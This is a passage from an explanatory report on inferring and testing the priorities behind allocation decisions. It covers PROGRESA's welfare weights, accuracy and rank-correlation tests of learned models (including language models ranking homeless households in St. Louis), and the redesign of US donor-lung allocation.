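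The researchers asked residents how a household would choose between cash and an outcome such as fewer sick days for a child, and then how much society should value that outcome compared with how much the parents do. Residents wanted children's health and schooling to get more weight than they expected parents to give them, and more than they had under the 1999 score. They wanted consumption to get relatively less weight than under the 1999 score, but more than they expected households to give it. Only the relative sizes of these impact weights are comparable, because the researchers rescaled the survey figures to match the estimates from the policy. Residents' answers to separate questions were also consistent with support for paternalism.

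### Choosing the values first

An official can also use the method in reverse, by choosing the weights, ranking households by the resulting values and predicting the outcomes. Björkegren and colleagues did this for five alternatives to the 1999 score, keeping the number of recipients the same. The three alternatives that each count only one outcome still use the welfare weights estimated from the 1999 score.

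| Ranking | Priority for indigenous households | Priority for higher log income | Log consumption | School days missed per child | Sick days per child |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actual 1999 score | 0.606 | −0.237 | 4.803 | 0.169 | 0.645 |
| Residents' preferences | 2.289 | −0.344 | 4.817 | 0.162 | 0.634 |
| Equal welfare weights | 1.987 | −0.183 | 4.819 | 0.169 | 0.649 |
| Only consumption counts | 2.372 | −0.375 | 4.819 | 0.172 | 0.651 |
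| Only schooling counts | −0.114 | 0.303 | 4.798 | 0.146 | 0.641 |
| Only health counts | −0.023 | 0.178 | 4.794 | 0.172 | 0.600 |

Equal welfare weights would have given indigenous households far more priority than they received, because they gained more consumption. Residents' preferences would have given them even more priority, mainly for the same reason. The residents' ranking would also have done slightly better than the actual ranking on all three average outcomes, while giving less priority to large families and to households with less educated heads.

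The predicted averages differ little between rankings. The best and worst results for consumption are only about 2.5 per cent apart. Most households in the sample were eligible, which probably left few places to reassign. The choice of ranking matters more for households near the cut-off than for the averages.

A ranking that counted only schooling would cut absences by about 14 per cent compared with the actual score, but it would favour smaller and richer households, even though its welfare weights count a richer household's gains for less. A ranking that counted only health would also favour richer households in the 2025 results, but it favoured poorer ones in the 2022 version, so that finding is unstable. The schooling-only ranking favours richer households in both versions, but this finding is still uncertain because the average effect on attendance was close to zero and the regression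 in the 2022 version found no clear difference by income. If the pattern is real, an official who wants to maximise attendance and also serve the poorest families first will have to decide how much of one goal to give up for the other.

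## Testing whether a learned model has the right priorities

Changing the assumptions could reverse the sign of PROGRESA's implied weight on indigenous households, so anyone who fits such a model needs a way to check its priorities. The "right" priorities here are those of the people or policy the model represents.

Researchers have six main tests, listed here roughly from weakest to strongest.

| Test | How a model with the wrong priorities can still pass |
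|---|---|
| Accuracy on held-out decisions | The priorities rarely conflict in the records |
| Agreement between rankings | The wrong priority produces a similar list |
| Recovery of planted values | Real people decide differently from simulated ones |
| Comparison of weights with stated priorities | Another part of the system changes the decisions |
| Cases where priorities conflict | The test covers too narrow a range of conflicts |
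| Prediction after a change | The change leaves old correlations intact |

### Why accuracy is weak evidence

Suppose a housing office makes 1,000 decisions, each between two applicants, and considers how ill they are and how long they have waited. The office puts illness first and always chooses the sicker applicant, who has waited longer than the other applicant in 900 of the decisions and less time in the other 100. A model that puts waiting time first gets 900 decisions right, so it scores 90 per cent even though it reverses the office's priorities.

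A second model ranks the priorities correctly but misreads 12 per cent of the files at random and makes the wrong choice on those. Its accuracy is 88 per cent, so a researcher who chooses by accuracy will pick the first model.

Testing on held-out decisions catches a model that has memorised its training cases, but it doesn't solve this problem, because the held-out decisions come from the same office and the two considerations agree in about 90 per cent of them too. More data would only make the 90 per cent figure more precise. The researcher has to separately score the cases where the two considerations conflict. The first model gets none of these right, and the second gets 88 per cent.

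Rosenfeld and Xu treat correct predictions as a scarce resource, so that choosing a model means choosing who gets them. In the example, all 100 of the first model's errors disadvantage very ill people who applied recently.

Accuracy also fails to show whether a model captures disagreement among people. If 55 out of 100 people would give a kidney to one patient and 45 to the other, a model that predicts the first choice with 99 per cent confidence has the same accuracy as one that predicts it with 55 per cent. *Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025) compared language models with people on simplified kidney allocations. Further training of a small set of parameters brought the models' answers closer to people's and made the models express indecision more often, but they still misjudged when indecision was appropriate. The paper suggests training models to match the spread of human answers. A test can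 likewise compare predicted probabilities with the share of people who chose each option.

As with the pooled kidney answers, a model of one person's choices can predict well while using the wrong rule. *Towards Cognitively-Faithful Decision-Making Models to Improve AI Alignment* describes people who, when allocating kidneys, cared only about whether a patient had any dependants, not how many. A model that adds a fixed amount for each dependant will agree with them whenever only one patient has dependants. But it will rank a patient with four dependants above a patient with one, while these people see no difference. Others counted how many features favoured each patient. Someone who does this will choose a patient who is slightly younger and drinks slightly less over one who has waited ten years longer, while a weighted sum might favour the one who has waited longer. If the test contains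 few pairs like these, using the wrong rule will hardly lower the model's score.

### Agreement between rankings

Many policies produce an ordered list, and researchers compare lists by rank correlation. One common measure, Kendall's τ (tau), counts pairs:

τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / all pairs

Four households make six pairs. If the official order is A, B, C, D, then:

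| Model's list | Pairs in the same order | τ | Housed if there are two places |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C, D | 6 | 1 | A and B |
| B, A, C, D | 5 | 0.67 | A and B |
| A, C, B, D | 5 | 0.67 | A and C |
| D, A, B, C | 3 | 0 | A and D |
| D, C, B, A | 0 | −1 | C and D |

The second and third lists have the same τ, but only the third would change who gets housed compared with the official list. A researcher therefore also has to check which households fall on each side of the cut-off. The fourth list has a τ of zero because one household is badly out of place, even though A, B and C are in the official order.

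Spearman's ρ (rho), another common measure, has the same range but compares items' positions instead of pairs of items. It penalises large differences in position more heavily, and its value for the fourth list is −0.2.

Rank correlation shares the main weakness of accuracy, since it can be high even when a model has the wrong priorities. If illness and waiting time put 90 per cent of pairs in the same order, a list based on waiting time alone has a Kendall's τ of 0.8 with a list based on illness alone.

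### Language models and homeless households

*Street-Level AI* (Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues, 2025) uses rank correlation to test whether language models could do part of a caseworker's job. Federal policy requires homelessness services in the United States to consider vulnerability when allocating scarce housing. Services in St. Louis have used two vulnerability scores, the VI-SPDAT and the RMFS. The VI-SPDAT is a short questionnaire used by more than a thousand communities in North America, with separate versions for single adults, families and young people. The RMFS measures risk and medical frailty.

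The researchers had questionnaire answers and scores for 1,584 households from 2021 to 2024. They ran the study in four steps:

1. They picked about 40 per cent of all possible pairs of households at random within each of the three groups.
2. For each pair, they gave a language model both sets of answers and asked which household should get transitional housing, a scarce programme of longer-term support. The other household would get an emergency shelter.
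3. They combined the choices into one list with an algorithm called Rank Centrality, which gives a household more credit for winning against households that themselves rank highly.
4. They repeated the whole procedure to get a second list from the same model.

To keep the data private, they used two models small enough to run on their own computers, Llama-3-8B and a DeepSeek model with 7 billion parameters. They did not train either model further. The table shows Spearman's ρ, with one figure for each run in the lower two rows.

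| Comparison | Single adults (325) | Families (698) | Young people (561) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama's two lists | 0.25 | 0.13 | 0.20 |
| DeepSeek's two lists | 0.48 | 0.28 | 0.03 |
| Llama and VI-SPDAT | −0.18, −0.19 | −0.07, −0.20 | −0.15, −0.16 |
| DeepSeek and VI-SPDAT | 0.12, 0.07 | 0.22, 0.17 | 0.06, 0.04 |

Rankings from different runs of the same model hardly agreed, so a household's place on the list depended largely on which run an office used. Each run used a different sample of pairs, but this probably explains little of the difference, since a single adult appeared in about 130 comparisons per run.

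A list that changes this much between runs can't agree closely with any other, but inconsistency doesn't fully explain the low agreement with the VI-SPDAT. If each run combined one underlying order with independent noise, runs that correlate at 0.25 with each other could still correlate at up to about 0.5 with another list. Llama's correlation with the VI-SPDAT was slightly negative in all six comparisons. Correlations with the RMFS were also close to zero, from −0.03 to 0.16.

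Pokharel and colleagues then measured how well each list predicted who received intensive housing help. They used the AUC, the probability that a household that received help ranks above one that didn't, where 0.5 is no better than chance. For single adults, the VI-SPDAT scored about 0.69, Llama scored 0.62 in both runs, and DeepSeek scored 0.52 and 0.51 in its two runs. For families and young people, no list scored above 0.57.

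The researchers conclude that the models predicted caseworkers' decisions less well than the official scores did. The evidence for this is weaker than the evidence of inconsistency. Only 68 single adults received help, and the margins of error for Llama and the VI-SPDAT overlap. Caseworkers were also supposed to use the scores, which gave the VI-SPDAT an advantage, and who got housing depended partly on what was available that week. For single adults, Llama's rankings were slightly negatively correlated with the VI-SPDAT's, yet both predicted who would get help better than chance. Llama's rankings may reflect something that affected caseworkers' decisions and that the VI-SPDAT doesn't measure.

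The VI-SPDAT is also not a reliable measure of vulnerability. *Toward AI Matching Policies in Homeless Services* (2025) reports findings from Los Angeles that White clients tended to score higher than others and that the score didn't accurately capture how vulnerable people were. A model that disagrees with the VI-SPDAT has failed to reproduce the official priorities, but it isn't necessarily worse at finding the people most in need.

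*Can LLMs Rank?* (Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by the same team, distinguishes two kinds of inconsistency. A model can contradict itself within one run by ranking A above B, B above C and C above A, which is called a circular triad. It can also produce a different ranking on each run. Someone who shuffled the households at random before each run, then answered every question according to the shuffled order, would produce no circular triads, but her rankings would be unrelated to each other.

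The team tested three small models on the St. Louis data and on hospital emergency patients. Llama produced the fewest circular triads in all four datasets. A Qwen model's lists varied least from run to run in all four, but it produced the most circular triads in three of them. The choice of model would therefore depend on which kind of inconsistency was checked. Neither check detects a consistent bias, so a model that always ranked men below women could pass both.

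### Recovering planted values

Nobody knows the true weights behind real decisions, so researchers can test a method on simulated choices whose weights they set themselves, as Pardeshi and colleagues did with the food-donation data. If the method can't recover those weights, its estimates from real records deserve little trust.

Nowak (2026) used simulated choices to test *AllotNet*, a choice model of who people think should get humanitarian aid first. The model will eventually learn from a survey in six languages, in which participants work through 27 dilemmas about a limited aid budget. Before the survey started, Nowak simulated a population with eight hidden moral types, each with its own weights on seven ethical criteria, and added regional differences and a bias towards people's own group. The simulated participants made about 98 million usable choices, and the model never had access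 to the weights behind them.

AllotNet ranked the seven criteria in exactly the planted order (Spearman's ρ = 1). This is unlikely to be luck, since there are 5,040 possible orders. However, the model correctly predicted only 70.6 per cent of the individual choices.

The low accuracy comes from noise that Nowak put into the choices. In the basic choice model, an option with a lead of 0.9 wins about 71 per cent of the time. Someone who knew the true weights would do best by always predicting that option, and would still be wrong about 29 per cent of the time. Nowak notes that a model with much higher accuracy would be fitting noise. AllotNet had the housing office's priorities in the right order, but because of this noise it scored well below the 90 per cent accuracy of the model that reversed them.

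Other planted values were harder to recover. AllotNet exaggerated one of the two regional differences that Nowak checked, though it got the direction right. It also sorted participants into groups, and about 84 per cent belonged to the most common hidden type in their group. Nowak is withholding the names of the criteria and their planted weights until 2030 so that future participants don't learn how their answers will be scored.

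The test does not establish whether real people have weights like these. The simulated participants mostly chose by adding up weighted criteria and random noise, which is close to how AllotNet models choices. Real participants might count features, ignore differences below a threshold, or refuse to trade one criterion for another. Nowak accepts that the checks show "nothing about human values".

The amount of data is also unrealistic. Nowak expects several thousand comparisons from each subgroup in the real survey, and plans to compare AllotNet with a statistical model better suited to small samples. When the paper was written, the survey had 206 responses from 12 people, mostly team members and acquaintances, and Nowak excluded all the responses. A simulation for a particular study would be more informative if it used the same number of choices and the same mix of cases as the study's data.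 In the housing example, it would show whether 100 conflicts are enough to tell which consideration comes first.

### Comparing weights with stated priorities

If a model has readable weights, a researcher can compare them with what officials or constituents say should come first, as the survey of Mexican residents did for PROGRESA. But the size of a weight depends on its units. Suppose a kidney model gives a patient 0.02 for each year younger and 0.3 for each dependant. The second weight is 15 times larger, but being 40 years younger adds 0.8, more than the 0.6 for two dependants. It is clearer to state the weights as a trade-off, with one dependant counting as much as being 15 years younger.

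The comparison also requires stable weights, because weights that change from run to run cannot be said to match any stated priority. *Street-Level AI* fitted a separate model to each language model's list to find out which questionnaire answers had influenced the list most. The five most influential answers overlapped little between two runs of the same model, and some of the shared answers had opposite effects in the two runs. Several of the most influential "answers" were questions that the household had left blank.

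A model's weights may not describe the decisions a system makes, even if they are stable and match the policy's documents. The planner in Nowak's system spends a fixed budget where it expects the most weighted benefit per dollar. Closing half of an eight-person household's shortfall counts for no more than closing half of a two-person household's, but it costs more. The planner therefore puts large households at a disadvantage, which an auditor who read only the weights would miss because none of them is for household size.

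### When priorities conflict

A more direct test is to write cases in which the priorities point to different choices. Ji (2026), in *Can Weight-Space Programming Alter Learned Ethical Priorities?*, did this with small neural networks that recommend one of two community workshops. In these cases, one workshop would help more people, but the organisers have made a stronger commitment to run the other. Ji edited the networks' parameters so that the networks would give more importance to the number of people helped, then tested whether their priorities had really changed.

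Each conflict appears twice, with the labels A and B swapped. The simpler score is the share of all answers that pick the larger workshop. The stricter score counts a conflict only if the network picks the larger workshop in both orders. A network that always answers "A" gets 50 per cent on the simpler score and zero on the stricter one.

In the first experiment, 12 networks had learned to keep every promise. Ji's edit made each network answer "Which option should the group choose?" as if the question were "Which option helps more people?". On the stricter score, the rate of choosing the larger workshop rose from 0 to 100 per cent. The networks still answered every factual question correctly, so the edit seemed to have changed only their priorities.

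Ji then scored the same answers against a more demanding rule. Under this rule, a network should keep a promise if the other workshop would help only one or two more people, and break it if that workshop would help at least three more. The edited networks made the right choice in every case with a large difference and in none with a small one. Their choices no longer depended on promises. The first test couldn't reveal this because it counted the workshop that would help more people as the right choice in every conflict. Ji had not designed the edit for the second rule, so the result is evidence about the first test more than about the editing method.

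The second experiment used a network that reads a description of each workshop and gives it a score:

score = number of people helped + weight of the commitment

Training had produced weights of about 12 for an ordinary promise and 24 for a formal pledge, which Ji changed to 2.5 and 4.5. The networks should then choose the other workshop over an ordinary promise when it would help at least three more people, and over a formal pledge when it would help at least five more. The table shows how often, on average, six separately trained networks made the choice described in each column, in both orders.

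| Network | Keeps promise, 1–2 more people | Breaks promise, 3–6 more | Keeps pledge, 1–4 more | Breaks pledge, 5–6 more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the edit | 91.7% | 8.3% | 100% | 0% |
| After the edit | 91.7% | 100% | 100% | 83.3% |
| Counts people only | 0% | 100% | 16.7% | 83.3% |
| Random edits of the same size | 56.7% | 47.5% | 97.9% | 6.7% |

The edited network and the one that only counts people do equally well when the difference is large, so only cases with small differences distinguish them. Whenever the edited network failed to break a formal pledge, it was because it had misread a number, for example by taking a room number for the number of people helped. A researcher who saw only the final choices might have concluded that the network still gave pledges too much weight. Ji could rule this out because the network's reading of each number was available separately.

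Swapping the labels also revealed that, under the new weights, the program's choice can change with the order of the workshops. The weights differ by exactly 2, so a formal pledge to help some number of people ties with an ordinary promise to help two more, and the program breaks ties in favour of whichever workshop comes first.

Conflict tests reveal priorities only within the range they cover. Before the edit, the networks seemed to treat promises as nearly absolute only because no workshop in the test would help more than six extra people. With a promise weight of 12, a promised workshop for 5 people scores 17 and would lose to an unpromised one for 20.

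Ji describes the experiments as exploratory. A language-model assistant designed both the edits and the evaluation, and the second network was built so that its two commitment weights were easy to find. It is unknown whether the editing method would work on an ordinary language model.

Researchers can still test an ordinary language model on conflict cases without editing it. In another part of *Street-Level AI*, Pokharel and colleagues gave eight models, including GPT-4 and Gemini 2.0, ten pairs of households that an earlier study had shown to 458 online workers. In one version, the models had only a prediction of how likely each household was to become homeless again. Seven of the eight tended to give the better housing to the lower-risk household, and only GPT-3.5 favoured the higher-risk one. Most of the models therefore conflicted with St. Louis's policy of serving the most vulnerable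 first. Ten pairs are few, but they are better evidence about this priority than a correlation near zero. Some of the online workers also favoured the lower-risk household, so a test that compared the models only with the public might have missed the conflict with the policy.

When test cases come from a real office's records, researchers can check the model against the office's decisions. Invented conflicts have no recorded decision, so researchers have to ask the officials what they would do or rely on a written rule. The officials' answers are stated preferences, with the weaknesses of any hypothetical choice.

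### After the policy or the population changes

A change in who applies can expose a model that relied on a coincidence. Suppose the housing office starts to receive more applications from people who recently became very ill, and illness and waiting time favour the same outcome in only 600 of the next 1,000 decisions. The accuracy of the model that puts waiting time first falls from 90 per cent to 60 per cent, while the model that has the right order but misreads some files stays at 88 per cent. This test uses the office's real decisions, so nobody has to invent cases in which illness and waiting time conflict.

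Researchers can test a model when the policy changes. If the office announces that waiting time will now come first, a model of its old priorities should mispredict its decisions, but only where illness and waiting time conflict. The researcher can swap the two priorities in the model, change nothing else and predict the next decisions. Similarly, a good model of NICE's past decisions should need only a new threshold to predict decisions made after the threshold increase of April 2026. If other weights also have to change, they may have reflected something the model left out. But officials sometimes change several practices at once, so a failed prediction doesn't prove that the original weights were wrong.

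Nowak gives an example of how hard it is to run a clean test on a new population. He used AllotNet's need score to rank surveyed households in Somalia, Bangladesh, Libya and Colombia, then compared the ranking with a standard measure of how well each household ate. Spearman's ρ between the two was 0.84 in the simulated population, 0.71 in Somalia, 0.70 in Bangladesh and 0.80 in Colombia. It was only 0.29 in Libya, where the survey had no income data and Nowak had to fill in every figure.

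The three higher correlations are less impressive than they look. The food measure is one of the inputs to AllotNet's score, so the agreement is partly built in, as Nowak acknowledges. An earlier version of the model had correlations of only 0.60, 0.41 and 0.49 in the same three countries. He then reduced the influence of unreliable data and reran the comparison on the same surveys. The surveys also contain no decisions about who should receive aid, so even a perfect correlation would show only that the score tracks hunger in a new population. Testing the model's priorities would require asking people in those countries whom they would help first.

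## How learned and actual priorities were compared for donor lungs

Between 2018 and 2023, the organisations that run organ transplants in the United States worked out which priorities their rules for donor lungs implied, asked patients and professionals what the priorities should be, and then replaced the rules.

### Thirty-six classes of patient

The Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN), run by the non-profit United Network for Organ Sharing (UNOS), makes the national rules for allocating organs. When a donor's lungs become available, a computer ranks the suitable patients on the waiting list, and the lungs go to the highest-ranked patient whose transplant team accepts them.

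*A revealed preference analysis to develop composite scores approximating lung allocation policy* (Stewart, Wood and colleagues, 2021) describes the rules in force in 2018. The rules first sorted patients into six zones by the distance between their transplant hospital and the donor's hospital. The nearest zone had a radius of 250 nautical miles. (All distances below are in nautical miles, each about 1.15 ordinary miles.) The rules then divided each zone by patients' age and by whether their blood type was identical to the donor's or only compatible with it, which produced 36 classes in a fixed order.

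Medical need affected a patient's place only within a class. The lung allocation score (LAS), which runs from 0 to 100, measured need for patients aged 12 and over. It combines how long a patient is expected to live during the next year without a transplant and with one, and gives the first twice as much weight. So a patient 251 miles away with an LAS of 90, who might soon die, ranked below a patient 249 miles away with an LAS of 30.

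The OPTN planned to abolish the classes and rank patients by a single score, a weighted sum of their attributes. *Update on the Continuous Distribution of Organs Project* (Alcorn, 2020) explains how the OPTN's lung committee, made up mostly of clinicians, would choose the weights. UNOS would estimate the weights implied by the existing rules and survey people about the weights they wanted. The committee would then compare the two sets with each other and with federal law in a "gap analysis". It would not have to follow the majority in the survey.

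### Turning the old rules into weights

Stewart and colleagues used 6,466 ranked lists for lungs from adult donors in 2018, with an average of 402 patients on each. They fitted the same kind of ranked choice model that other researchers used for Norwegian roads and PROGRESA. The result was

score = 0.040 × LAS − 0.007 × distance + 1.008 × blood type − 1.601 × (under 12)

where blood type is 1 if it is identical to the donor's and −1 if not. A fixed algorithm had produced these lists, so the random term in the model only absorbs the ways in which a weighted sum misdescribes the rules.

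The coefficients imply that a 25-point lead on the LAS counts as much as being 143 miles closer to the donor. An identical blood type counts as much as being 288 miles closer, or about 50 LAS points. A second model, for lungs from donors under 18, had almost the same coefficients, except that the coefficient for children under 12 was +1.946 instead of -1.601, because the old rules offered children's lungs to nearby children first.

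The researchers then ranked patients by the fitted score and compared these rankings with the real lists. On 2,359 of the adult lists, Kendall's τ averaged 0.80 and Spearman's ρ 0.93, so the score reverses about one pair of patients in ten. These errors matter more near the top of the list, since transplant teams usually accept lungs within the first few offers.

Some of the errors involve the sickest patients. Stewart and colleagues compare two adults with the donor's blood type. One has an LAS of 50 and is 200 miles away, and the other has an LAS of 90 and is 251 miles away. Their scores are

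0.040 × 50 − 0.007 × 200 + 1.008 = 1.61
0.040 × 90 − 0.007 × 251 + 1.008 = 2.85

The score ranks the sicker patient first, while the old rules ranked her second. It therefore misdescribes the old policy here, but anyone who disliked the policy's hard boundaries would consider the score an improvement. The team wanted the score both to describe the old policy and to replace it, and UNOS saw it as a possible fallback if people couldn't agree on anything more ambitious.

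Under the old rules, an extra mile made no difference within a zone, and no amount of medical need could make up for being in the next zone out. The coefficient of −0.007 averages these two extremes and doesn't describe how the rules treated any particular pair of patients.

### Where the 81 per cent came from

To rank the attributes by importance, Stewart and colleagues multiplied each coefficient by the full range of its attribute. The farthest patient in the data was 4,415 miles from the donor, so distance could change the score by 0.007 × 4,415, or about 30.9 points. The LAS could change it by 3.8, blood type by 2.0 and age by 1.6. Distance therefore accounted for 30.9 of 38.4 points, or 81 per cent.

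This percentage depends heavily on the farthest distance considered. The same coefficients give very different shares if the range is shorter:

| Farthest patient considered | Share for proximity | Share for medical priority |
|---|---|---|
| 4,415 miles | 81% | 10% |
| 1,000 miles | 48% | 27% |
| 500 miles | 32% | 35% |

Alcorn (2020) acknowledges in a note in *Continuous Distribution of Lungs Summer 2020 Prioritization Exercise* that 4,415 miles may be too far for a real transplant, and that less extreme distances give a much lower figure. The exchange rates avoid this problem because they don't depend on the range.

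Stewart and colleagues also warn that the weights may not reflect what policymakers intended. The analysis doesn't estimate how much each patient would gain from a transplant at a given distance, so it can't show whether policymakers valued proximity in itself or used it to keep organs from deteriorating in transit.

### Comparing attributes in pairs

To find out what people wanted, UNOS used the analytic hierarchy process, which the mathematician Thomas Saaty developed in the 1970s. Participants see two attributes at a time, say which is more important, and rate the difference from 1 (equal) to 9 (extreme). A rating of 4 is taken to mean "four times as important", and the reverse comparison gets a value of one quarter.

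In an invented example, a participant rates survival after the transplant as equal in importance to both urgency and efficiency, but rates urgency as four times as important as efficiency. A common way to calculate the weights is to multiply the ratings in each row, take the cube root (because there are three attributes), and scale the results to add up to 100 per cent.

| | Urgency | Survival | Efficiency | Cube root of product | Weight |
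|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Urgency | 1 | 1 | 4 | 1.59 | 49% |
| Survival | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.00 | 31% |
| Efficiency | ¼ | 1 | 1 | 0.63 | 20% |

Urgency ends up with 1.6 times the weight of survival, although she called them equal. This happens because her answers contradict each other and the calculation spreads the contradiction over all the weights. If she had also rated survival as four times as important as efficiency, urgency and survival would each have got 44 per cent of the weight. The lung committee had the same problem when some members tried to give urgency and survival equal weight and were surprised that the committee's combined answers favoured urgency by 2.2 to 1.

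### Who answered

In 2020, 196 people completed the exercise, taking eight minutes on average. According to the summary of the committee's 15 October meeting (OPTN, 2020), 44 per cent worked at transplant hospitals, 31 per cent were patients, donors or their relatives, and 9 per cent worked for organ procurement organisations, which recover organs from donors. The rest were other professionals, laboratory staff and members of the public. Many of the patients lived around Washington, D.C., because a committee member there had encouraged them to take part. Only about ten participants were waiting for a transplant or related to someone who was.

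The groups disagreed most about urgency and past donors. Only the hospital professionals ranked medical urgency first. The procurement staff ranked people who had donated an organ first, while every other group ranked them last or second to last. All the groups wanted survival after the transplant to count for more than it did in the LAS. Members of the public gave it the most weight, at 64 per cent of the combined weight of survival and urgency, compared with 33 per cent in the LAS.

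In his main comparison, Alcorn weights the six groups equally. This stops the roughly 86 hospital professionals from dominating, but it makes the answers of about eight laboratory workers count as much as all of theirs combined. He reminds the committee that the exercise was not an opinion poll.

### The gap between the weights

The committee compared the first three columns of figures below in October 2020. The fourth column shows the committee's weights after it repeated the exercise, as reported in the summary of its November meeting (OPTN, 2020). The last column shows the weights that Miller and Alcorn (2021) submitted to the OPTN's board in *Establish Continuous Distribution of Lungs*. All figures are percentages.

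| Attribute | Old rules | Community | Committee, first attempt | Committee, second attempt | Proposed to the board |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical urgency | 7 | 18 | 27 | 29 | 25 |
| Survival after transplant | 3 | 19 | 10 | 13 | 25 |
| Age | 4 | 22 | 26 | 31 | 20 |
| Hard to match biologically | 5 | 18 | 19 | 17 | 15 |
| Past organ donor | none | 11 | 9 | 4 | 5 |
| Proximity or efficiency | 81 | 10 | 9 | 6 | 10 |

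(Alcorn's table prints 10 per cent for the committee's first weight on patients who are hard to match, which leaves the column 9 points short of 100. The 19 per cent here follows from the total he gives for the committee's weights on equity.)

The community put access for patients under 18 first and efficiency last. Part of the large gap on proximity comes from comparing different things. The 81 per cent measures the difference between a patient at the donor's hospital and one 4,415 miles away. Survey participants rated "placement efficiency", which covered travel costs and other inconveniences of distance. The survey didn't specify a distance, so some participants may have pictured a two-hour drive and others a flight across the continent.

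The table understates the gap on age, because the old rules' 4 per cent for adult donors' lungs favoured patients aged 12 and over, while the community's 22 per cent favoured the young. Under the old rules, the biological attribute covered only whether a patient's blood type was identical to the donor's, but in the survey it also covered height and antibodies that rule out many donors. Stewart and colleagues never estimated separate weights for urgency and survival. The 7 and 3 per cent come from dividing the weight on the LAS according to the LAS formula.

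But differences in definition can't fully explain the gap on proximity. The old rules ranked every patient in a nearer zone ahead of every patient in a farther one, regardless of how ill each was, and almost no one in the survey wanted anything like that.

### The committee's doubts

OPTN (2020), in its summary of the 23 October meeting, records the committee's debate about the gap. One member proposed keeping the weight on proximity at about 80 per cent for now and changing other things first. Others worried that small hospitals couldn't afford to fly out for more organs, and that some might close. But when members voted informally on pairs of attributes, they ranked efficiency lower nearly every time, and they chose children's access over it by 18 votes to none.

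They then repeated the survey and lowered the weight on efficiency from 9 to 6 per cent. This surprised UNOS staff after so much talk of practical problems. They calculated that at 6 per cent, lungs would be sent across the country to a patient whose LAS was only 15 points higher. Under the old rules, 15 points were worth about 86 miles on average. One member said the committee probably didn't really want 6 per cent.

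The weight on age raised similar doubts. Some members argued that children should come first because they have lived less of their lives, which philosophers call the "fair innings" argument. Others thought that patients with very few compatible donors needed priority more, since a child might easily get another offer. They were troubled by an example in which a 16-year-old, a 20-year-old and a 75-year-old with many antibodies competed for the same lungs. Priority for age would favour the 16-year-old and priority for hard-to-match patients would favour the 75-year-old, so the 20-year-old would lose either way. In November, staff pointed out that with a 31 per cent weight on age, a child 5,000 miles away would rank ahead of an adult in the donor's own hospital.

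The committee had some evidence that distance mattered less than surgeons had feared. An analysis by the Scientific Registry of Transplant Recipients found no relationship between the distance lungs travelled and how long their recipients lived. But Alcorn notes that hospitals refuse lungs when they expect the journey to damage them. The finding therefore covers journeys surgeons were willing to risk, and is weaker evidence about the longer journeys a new policy might require.

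Federal rules also supported a lower weight on proximity. They forbid the OPTN from basing allocation on where a patient lives or is listed, except as far as other aims, such as efficient placement, require it. A large weight on proximity therefore needed a justification beyond the long use of the old rules.

### From weights to outcomes

The committee members were unsure what effect their own weights would have, so they asked the registry to simulate several sets, including some extreme ones. Of the four sets in the first round, two were close to the committee's answers, with 6 per cent for efficiency, a third raised efficiency to 40 per cent, and the fourth raised biology to 40 per cent.

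OPTN (2021), a summary of a February meeting, reports that simulated deaths on the waiting list fell by half under the first two. Patients with blood type O, who have the fewest compatible donors, benefited especially. But patients with a low LAS received a smaller share of the transplants. One member feared that these patients would not get an offer until they were on a ventilator. Another asked how well such simulations had predicted past changes. Registry staff replied that an earlier version had correctly predicted the direction of change but not the exact numbers.

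Researchers from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) offered a way to start from the outcomes instead. In *Applying Analytics to Design Lung Transplant Allocation Policy*, Papalexopoulos, Alcorn and colleagues (2023) describe the method:

1. A computer draws many random sets of the six weights and simulates each one.
2. For each outcome, such as deaths or median distance, it fits a linear equation that predicts the outcome from the weights.
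3. A user sets targets, for example a median distance of at most 200 miles and no fewer transplants for children.
4. The computer finds the weights that minimise deaths while meeting the targets, which takes seconds because it no longer has to run the simulation.

Papalexopoulos and colleagues think people find it easier to debate outcomes than weights, and the committee's difficulties with 6 per cent support this. Their analysis suggested giving efficiency a weight of 10 per cent. At lower weights, lungs travelled farther but few extra lives were saved, and at higher weights deaths rose noticeably. One weakness is that the simulation used data on patients and donors from 2009 to 2011.

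The registry then ran a second round on more recent data. It varied the weight on efficiency and the ratio of urgency to survival, and it measured survival over five years after the transplant instead of one. Miller and Alcorn give these results:

| Urgency to survival | Efficiency | Waiting-list deaths | Median distance (miles) | Lungs likely to fly | Died within two years of transplant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
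| Old rules | – | 435 | 195 | 81% | 23.4% |
| 1 to 1 | 10% | 260 | 353 | 79% | 23.4% |
| 1 to 1 | 15% | 269 | 283 | 73% | 23.6% |
| 1 to 1 | 20% | 280 | 236 | 69% | 24.1% |
| 2 to 1 | 10% | 231 | 345 | 78% | 23.7% |
| 2 to 1 | 15% | 236 | 288 | 74% | 24.1% |
| 2 to 1 | 20% | 247 | 245 | 71% | 23.9% |

Most of the fall in deaths doesn't depend on the exact weight given to efficiency. At a ratio of 1 to 1, deaths drop from 435 to 280 with efficiency weighted at 20 per cent. Lowering that weight to 10 per cent prevents another 20 deaths but raises the median distance by half. Flights become less common than under the old rules even though the median distance rises, because the new distance scale favours patients within driving range but lets lungs travel farther for the very sick.

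The committee chose the second row, with equal weights for urgency and survival and 10 per cent for efficiency. It accepted 29 more simulated deaths on the waiting list than under the 2-to-1 version, while the share of recipients who died within two years was only 0.3 percentage points lower. The simulation may understate the benefit, because registry staff had said that their models tend to show little variation in survival after a transplant, and because the committee cared about survival over five years, not two. The final balance between urgency and survival was closer to the community's answers than to the committee's own, which had favoured urgency by more than 2 to 1.

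Each patient gets a rating from 0 to 100 on every attribute, and the new score multiplies each rating by the attribute's weight. Urgency has a weight of 25 per cent, so a patient rated 75.6 on urgency gets 18.9 points for it. The urgency scale is curved, so having one day less to live adds more points for a patient with four days left than for one with 100. The committee used this curve to address its dispute about distance. The sickest patients can now gain enough points to receive lungs from far away, but most others can't.

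The analysis described the old rules well enough, but the people responsible for those rules did not treat it as a guide to what the new ones should be. Stewart and colleagues saw the inferred weights mainly as a way for people to compare the existing policy with the one they wanted.

### Since March 2023

The new policy took effect on 9 March 2023. *Extracorporeal membrane oxygenation bridge to transplant in the era of the lung composite allocation score* cites studies that found shorter waits and lower waiting-list mortality, but puts that mortality at nearly 20 per cent. According to *Transplant Access, Waitlist Outcomes, and Survival Among Candidates With Lung-Liver Listing Intent*, early national analyses also suggest better access for some groups the old rules disadvantaged, including patients who need more than one organ.

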